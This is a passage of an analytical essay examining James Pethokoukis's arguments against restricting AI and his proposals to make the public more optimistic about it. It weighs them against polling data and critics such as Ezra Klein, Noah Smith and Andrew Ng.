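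That may explain why some people support a ban, but it does not show that a ban is a bad idea. It also does not fit every supporter. James Miller, a free-market economist who has appeared on Pethokoukis's podcast, puts the chance of disaster from AI above 90%, according to Personal Learnings. He does not object to markets in general. He argues that anything smarter than people will escape their control, whatever its goals.

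Pethokoukis has a better argument against policies based on forecasts of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), he found the economics of a scenario called AI 2040 weak even if its claims about the technology are accepted, so he questioned the policy advice built on it. His objection is fair where that advice depends on very fast growth or sudden mass unemployment, but weaker where it depends on the risk of losing control of an AI system, because slower economic growth would offer little reassurance about that risk.

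### The race with China

His case for keeping up the pace rests heavily on China. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asked readers to imagine a news alert in late 2022 announcing that a Chinese company, such as Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, had unveiled a powerful AI. China would then have led, and he wanted officials to keep that possibility in mind as they wrote rules for American developers. He returned to the subject in September with *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad*. His concern is partly about freedom. Personal Learnings quotes a 2025 post in which he said a world with Chinese-developed AGI would be "far worse and possibly irreparable."

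Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities, that some of its promoters want government contracts and looser regulation, and that it harms international cooperation when cooperation is most needed. Miller argues that racing China makes the danger worse and that cooperation is the only way out. According to Personal Learnings, Pethokoukis argued in May 2025 that Washington and Beijing should already be discussing what happens after AGI arrives, though he opposed a pause.

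The China argument is strongest against a ban or a long pause that binds only American companies, since Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. It is much weaker against a requirement to publish safety tests, because the delay would be short. Its strength depends on how much delay a rule would cause, and Pethokoukis implicitly accepts this in the policy he prefers.

### A report card instead of a permit

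That policy is the "report card" of his May title. According to Personal Learnings, he would require AI companies to publicly disclose their safety practices and have an independent party verify them. He opposes prior approval because existing laws already cover most uses of a general-purpose technology, and because heavy approval rules would protect the largest companies from new competitors. He still wants some rules because he takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously.

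His proposal can be compared with a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports the bill and describes how it would work. Independent verifiers would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office. That office would work with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts to decide what level of risk is acceptable. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

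Both plans use independent verification, but of different things. The report card would check whether a company's safety practices were what it claimed. The bill would require testing the product itself against a government standard, an approach the Examiner article likens to a crash test. A company could pass the first check by honestly reporting weak precautions, as long as customers and investors were left to judge them. That might be enough for ordinary business software. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone attack a water utility, because the people harmed would often have had no say in whether to use it.

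Pethokoukis advises politicians to resist majority opinion when it favors prior approval or a halt, and to help change it over the longer run. Public opinion still matters to him, because he argues that progress requires social licence, meaning public consent. But he wants leaders to win that consent for continued development, while many of his critics want leaders to act on the public's existing worry.

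### The case that the polls justify rules

The best reply to him starts from his own idea of consent. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, far more Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control than are mainly worried about AI. Many supporters of rules must therefore have mixed or even favorable views of the technology, so it would be a mistake to call them all Down Wing. YouGov's finding that most Americans see great promise in AI supports this.

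Beier and MacCarthy (2026) build on this combination of hope and distrust. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, they argue that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI and allow the technology to flourish. They reject both industry self-regulation and strict approval before release. If they are right, sensible rules would help protect the social licence that Pethokoukis fears AI could lose. No poll has tested whether a law would raise trust, and a badly enforced law might lower it.

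Others see the polls as a reason for a political fight. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, criticized Trump's December 2025 executive order, which directed his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. They urged candidates of either party to campaign against the harms of AI and what they saw as the order's favors to industry. Hawley, on the right, is similarly hostile to Silicon Valley in his defense of working people. Their arguments have little to do with wanting to stop economic growth, and they show why a coalition for regulation could hold together despite disagreement on nearly everything else.

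The polls give less guidance on the details of regulation. People who want AI under human control are endorsing a goal that Pethokoukis could share, and the majority who think AI is moving too fast may not want a federal agency to approve each model. Questions that named a particular rule and its likely cost would measure support for regulation much better, and that support would probably fall as the cost became clearer.

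Writers who share his outlook have offered two answers. The Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026) grants that AI will create real risks and that the instinct to review it "may come from a reasonable place," but argues that a federal checkpoint would make innovators wait for Washington's approval. That argument applies to permits but largely not to disclosure or product testing. The R Street Institute argues that AI could lower the living costs that voters put first. This fits Pethokoukis's reading of the election better than any warning about China does, though voters who see their electricity bills rise near a new data center will want to see the savings before they accept the argument.

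## His case for changing public attitudes

Pethokoukis argues that people accept the disruption rapid progress brings to jobs, companies and communities only when they can imagine a future they would want to live in. He therefore does not expect new technology and better policy to win the public over by themselves, and he thinks anyone who wants more AI has to change beliefs as well as laws. He made this case in his 2023 book, *The Conservative Futurist*, and has since applied it to AI.

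### From gloomy stories to slow growth

Pethokoukis starts with US productivity, or output per hour of work, whose growth collapsed in 1973 and has recovered only briefly since, around 2000. In an essay for TIME in early 2024, he called this the Great Downshift and estimated that the economy would be about 50% larger, at $40 trillion instead of $26 trillion, if the earlier pace had continued. He accepts that a slowdown this large has no single cause, and that inventions such as electrification and the combustion engine had already delivered most of their gains. But he also blames the country for cutting back on research after the Apollo Moon landings and passing environmental laws that made it hard to build.

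He thinks those choices reflected a change in what Americans believed about the future. *The Population Bomb* (1968) and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of collapse, and Hollywood began "delivering a steady diet of dystopia." He also cites the Yale economist Ray Fair, who inferred from falling infrastructure spending and persistent budget deficits that the United States became less "future oriented" around 1970. Pessimism can then reinforce itself, because a society that expects the worst permits and builds less, which slows its economy. He says in Human Progress' *Reclaiming Our Sci-Fi Future* that a slowing economy makes it harder to be positive.

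He applies the same reasoning to AI. In TIME he asked whether it was any wonder that three-fourths of Americans wanted to slow AI down when their "cultural touchstone" was *The Terminator*. He added that President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain shortly before issuing his 2023 executive order on AI. In his May 2026 post on commencement speeches, Pethokoukis again listed popular culture among the reasons for students' fear, along with executives' job forecasts and TikTok videos.

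Ezra Klein, a liberal journalist who was writing a book about why America struggles to build, questioned the history in The Ezra Klein Show's *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast* (2024). He asked why no other rich country had raced ahead if American mistakes caused the slowdown. Pethokoukis replied that research had become harder everywhere and that other countries had made their own mistakes. That answer is reasonable, but it means American culture explains less of the slowdown. Klein also suggested that people base their visions of the future on what they see around them, and that by the late 1960s many Americans disliked what they saw. On that view, gloomy films reflected this discontent more than they caused it.

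The evidence on films favors Klein, because Americans liked computers in 1999, and South Koreans have access to the same films but fear AI less. The economics writer Noah Smith also points out in Noahpinion's *I love AI. Why doesn't everyone?* that most science fiction machines are friendly, from R2-D2 in *Star Wars* to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*.

Pethokoukis's optimism came from his family's experience as well as from the *Star Trek* reruns he grew up on. In *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised, with James Pethokoukis*, he told Lindsey (2024) that local churches brought his family food during the recession of the early 1980s. By the end of the decade, his mother had saved enough to buy him Air Jordan sneakers, which made "a massive impression."

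### What he would do about it

Pethokoukis wants more hopeful fiction, so that people can picture what they would gain from taking risks. He praises Jeff Bezos for having Amazon continue *The Expanse*, a series in which humanity survives climate change and settles the solar system, and he suggests that more billionaires pay for optimistic media. He would have schools assign Jules Verne, Jack London and newer books such as *The Martian* to raise a generation more willing to take risks. The Washington Examiner's *The optimistic conservative's guide to the future* suggests that Apple and SpaceX might not exist without people who grew up on *Star Trek*. That may be true, but inspiring a few thousand engineers is much easier than reassuring a country, and the engineers were presumably inclined to like technology already.

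He also proposes a "Genesis Clock" as an answer to the Doomsday Clock, the symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. His clock would track progress, such as falling extreme poverty and advances toward cheap, clean energy, to draw attention to possibilities instead of limits. World's Fairs would let people see new technology up close, as the 1964 fair in New York did with a ride through the world of tomorrow. Large projects on the scale of Apollo, perhaps even a space elevator, would excite people. These ideas may suit fusion or spaceflight, which few people encounter, better than AI, which people already have on their phones.

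His most substantial remedy is faster economic growth. He cites a Harvard study which found that people who grow up in times of abundance tend to believe everyone can gain, while those who grow up in harder times tend to see one person's gain as another's loss. To speed up growth, he would loosen environmental rules from the 1970s and return research spending to Apollo-era levels. The mechanism is plausible and fits the 1999 results, which came during a boom. But the study concerns the conditions people grow up in, so faster growth now would mostly change the attitudes of today's children.

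The gains might also be hard to notice. In *AI: An Engine of Human Progress*, an essay for The Dispatch, Pethokoukis wrote that AI could plausibly add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. If the higher figure applied equally to everyone's income, a family earning $80,000 would have an extra $400 in the first year. After 20 years its income would be about 10% higher than otherwise, but few families would know to credit AI.

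His May 2026 post is about persuasion in the ordinary sense. He advises speakers to:

- describe how earlier inventions disrupted work and then created jobs nobody had predicted, such as the 65,000 social media managers who followed the internet;
- compare executives' predictions with those of economists, who expect growth of about 2.5% in the near term if AI makes moderate progress;
- concede that this time might be different;
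- describe a better world and what it will cost.

Pethokoukis's case is more candid than most advocacy. He tells speakers that travel agency employment has fallen 60% from its peak, and that AI's dangers "are real, but so is the promise."

But candor may not be enough. Students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, even though he told them their fear was rational and that they could shape how AI develops, according to Fortune's *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (2026). One student thought the speech "felt like a big advertisement." A music executive in Tennessee who told graduates to "deal with it" was also booed. Pethokoukis grants that some students would have jeered any Silicon Valley billionaire. If so, advocates need to find different speakers at least as much as they need to improve the speeches.

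### More use, less approval

The March 2026 survey in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) casts doubt on some advocates' hope that people will come to like AI as they use it. In eleven months, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by eleven points, and the share who expected this in education rose from 54% to 64%. Trust in AI's answers hardly changed, with 76% trusting them only some of the time or hardly ever.

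Generation Z's answers also weaken the hope that familiarity with AI is enough to produce approval. Quinnipiac, which defined the generation as people born from 1997 to 2008, found that 64% of them said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers. Yet 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of boomers. Some of that gap, however, may be because young people have more of their careers ahead of them and so more to lose.

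Quinnipiac's results by self-reported knowledge are more revealing:

| How much people say they know about AI | Very or somewhat excited | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 44% | 79% | 50% |
| A good amount | 44% | 83% | 39% |
| Just some | 37% | 83% | 35% |
| Hardly anything | 12% | 70% | 31% |

People who claim to know more about AI are much more excited about it and also more likely to be very concerned. Only about 200 respondents claimed to know a great deal, so the figures in the top row are rough. Still, knowledge seems to go with stronger feelings of both kinds, and many of the best-informed people probably see both large benefits and large dangers.

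None of this shows how using AI affects a particular person's opinion of it. Use could make individuals more optimistic even as national opinion worsens. Suppose that starting to use AI made someone ten percentage points more likely to expect more good than harm. A 14-point rise in use would then lift the national figure by only 1.4 points. If bad news about jobs also lowered everyone's chance of giving that answer by five or six points, the national figure would fall by about four, which is what Quinnipiac found.

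People's opinions of AI may also affect whether they use it. In a survey by the publicity firm Edelman, 70% of Americans who rarely use AI gave lack of trust as a reason, and 12% said the technology intimidated them. Polls also count people as users even if employers or products force AI on them, as Krugman describes. Researchers could separate these effects by interviewing the same people before and after they start using AI, or by giving a random half of a group of non-users access and comparing the two halves later.

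### Which messages appeal

A message test offers some support for Pethokoukis's advice to describe a better world. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports how American voters responded to statements about AI. The most popular positive statement was Sam Altman's claim that faster scientific progress would greatly improve life, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. But voters agreed much more with calls for careful stewardship, and even with condemnation, than with expansive praise. A speaker who promises cures would probably do better by also supporting safeguards.

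The 38% who agreed with the statement may already have been favorable to AI, so their agreement doesn't show that it changed their minds. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show the statement to a random half of the sample, then ask everyone the same question about AI and compare the two groups' answers.

*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, describes a large study that also bears on the *Terminator* theory. A British group tested messages designed to raise alarm about AI. Warnings about human extinction largely failed, while messages about warfare and the environment worked better. If a direct warning of extinction moves few people, a film about killer robots probably moves few as well, although years of films could have effects that one message does not. Pethokoukis has a different complaint about such warnings. According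 to Personal Learnings, his September 2025 post on p(doom), a common term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, was subtitled "Why doomer talk makes policy action less likely."

Public attitudes toward AI may depend more on its material benefits than on its image. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 55% of people who expected AI to benefit everyone economically were optimistic about its long-term impact, while 69% of those who doubted this were pessimistic. Optimists may expect good outcomes in general, so this doesn't prove that sharing the gains would change minds. But it suggests that advocates should explain who will gain as well as how much.

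### Smith and Ng

Noah Smith shares Pethokoukis's puzzlement. He uses AI every day, calls it the "little robot friend" he always wanted, and thinks many Americans' hostility to it is unreasonable. He grants some of their worries, including those about deepfakes, weaker critical thinking and the careers of artists and translators. But he has little faith in correcting people, and his main example is water. By one calculation he cites, AI used about 0.04% of the freshwater America consumed in 2023, even counting the power plants that supply its electricity, yet people still believe it drains water supplies. Krugman still lists water among the drawbacks of data centers. Smith concludes that he can't do much about the anger, though AI companies could probably improve their image.

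Ng says it is up to the AI industry to improve public attitudes. In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he warns that distrust slows adoption, blocks projects and invites laws that hamper AI, citing a Google data center in Indiana that local protests stopped. He wants developers to build products that help people more, because many hear "higher productivity" as "my boss will make more money." He also wants them to train workers, admit harms and stop exaggerating AI's dangers to make it look powerful. His company, DeepLearning.AI, provides training, so he has an interest in that recommendation.

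Pethokoukis and Ng agree that executives' frightening forecasts have done damage. But Pethokoukis mostly wants to change how the public sees the future, while Ng wants the people who build AI to behave differently. Ng's approach better fits Americans' low trust in AI companies. It is also more practical because a company can change its own conduct much faster than anyone can change how Hollywood behaves.

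### If the worries are reasonable

Pethokoukis's case assumes that the public is mistaken. He writes in TIME that humans have an innate bias against change and fear big changes to their jobs even when the result might be higher pay. That justifies persuasion when the higher pay arrives, but a translator who expects lower pay is not showing a bias, and a hopeful novel would not replace the lost income. *Accelerating to Where?*, a review of his book in The New Atlantis, objects more broadly that Pethokoukis treats disputes about what people want as if they were technical problems, and that no amount of growth will settle questions about surveillance, pornography or tampering with human nature.

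Pethokoukis has replied to parts of this. In The Dispatch, he wrote that concerns about superintelligence should not be dismissed, but that holding back AI now because of them would "confuse speculative risk with present opportunity." He compared it to banning gene editing for fear of genetic superhumans, and losing cures for cancer as a result. On present harms, he argued that earlier technologies also unsettled societies, and people ended up richer and longer-lived. He favored taking the gains and working to "manage the downsides as they emerge," but did not say how, or who would pay.

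In August 2026, Pethokoukis answered Gregory Conti, a Princeton scholar who had argued that today's chatbots amount to cognitive and moral surrender. Conti's argument is close to the worry Americans most often give Pew, which is about human skills. Pethokoukis summarized his reply in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #45*, saying that people still prize art made by humans and that AI's effect on education is a "solvable worry" as well as an opportunity for tutoring. He may be right about tutoring, but people still have reason to worry about a solvable problem until someone solves it.

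That same month, Pethokoukis (2026) explained public opposition in a way that fits poorly with his emphasis on culture. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, he wrote that ordinary Americans who dislike a new data center have reasons that are "prosaic rather than cinematic." In his account, they think it takes too much power, land or water, and vague fears about jobs or runaway machines play a smaller role. He criticized activists more harshly, accusing them of using data centers to attack AI itself. If he is right about ordinary opponents, cheaper electricity would do more to change their minds than science fiction such as *The Expanse*.

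His favorite example of a change in attitudes is the revival of nuclear power in Europe and Japan. He told Human Progress that people's views of technology are hard to poll, but that this revival is "a great stand-in." In TIME he credited it to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the difficulty of cutting carbon emissions with wind and solar alone. Countries returned to nuclear power because they needed it, and AI may likewise gain more support from useful results, such as a drug that works, than from a better story about the future.
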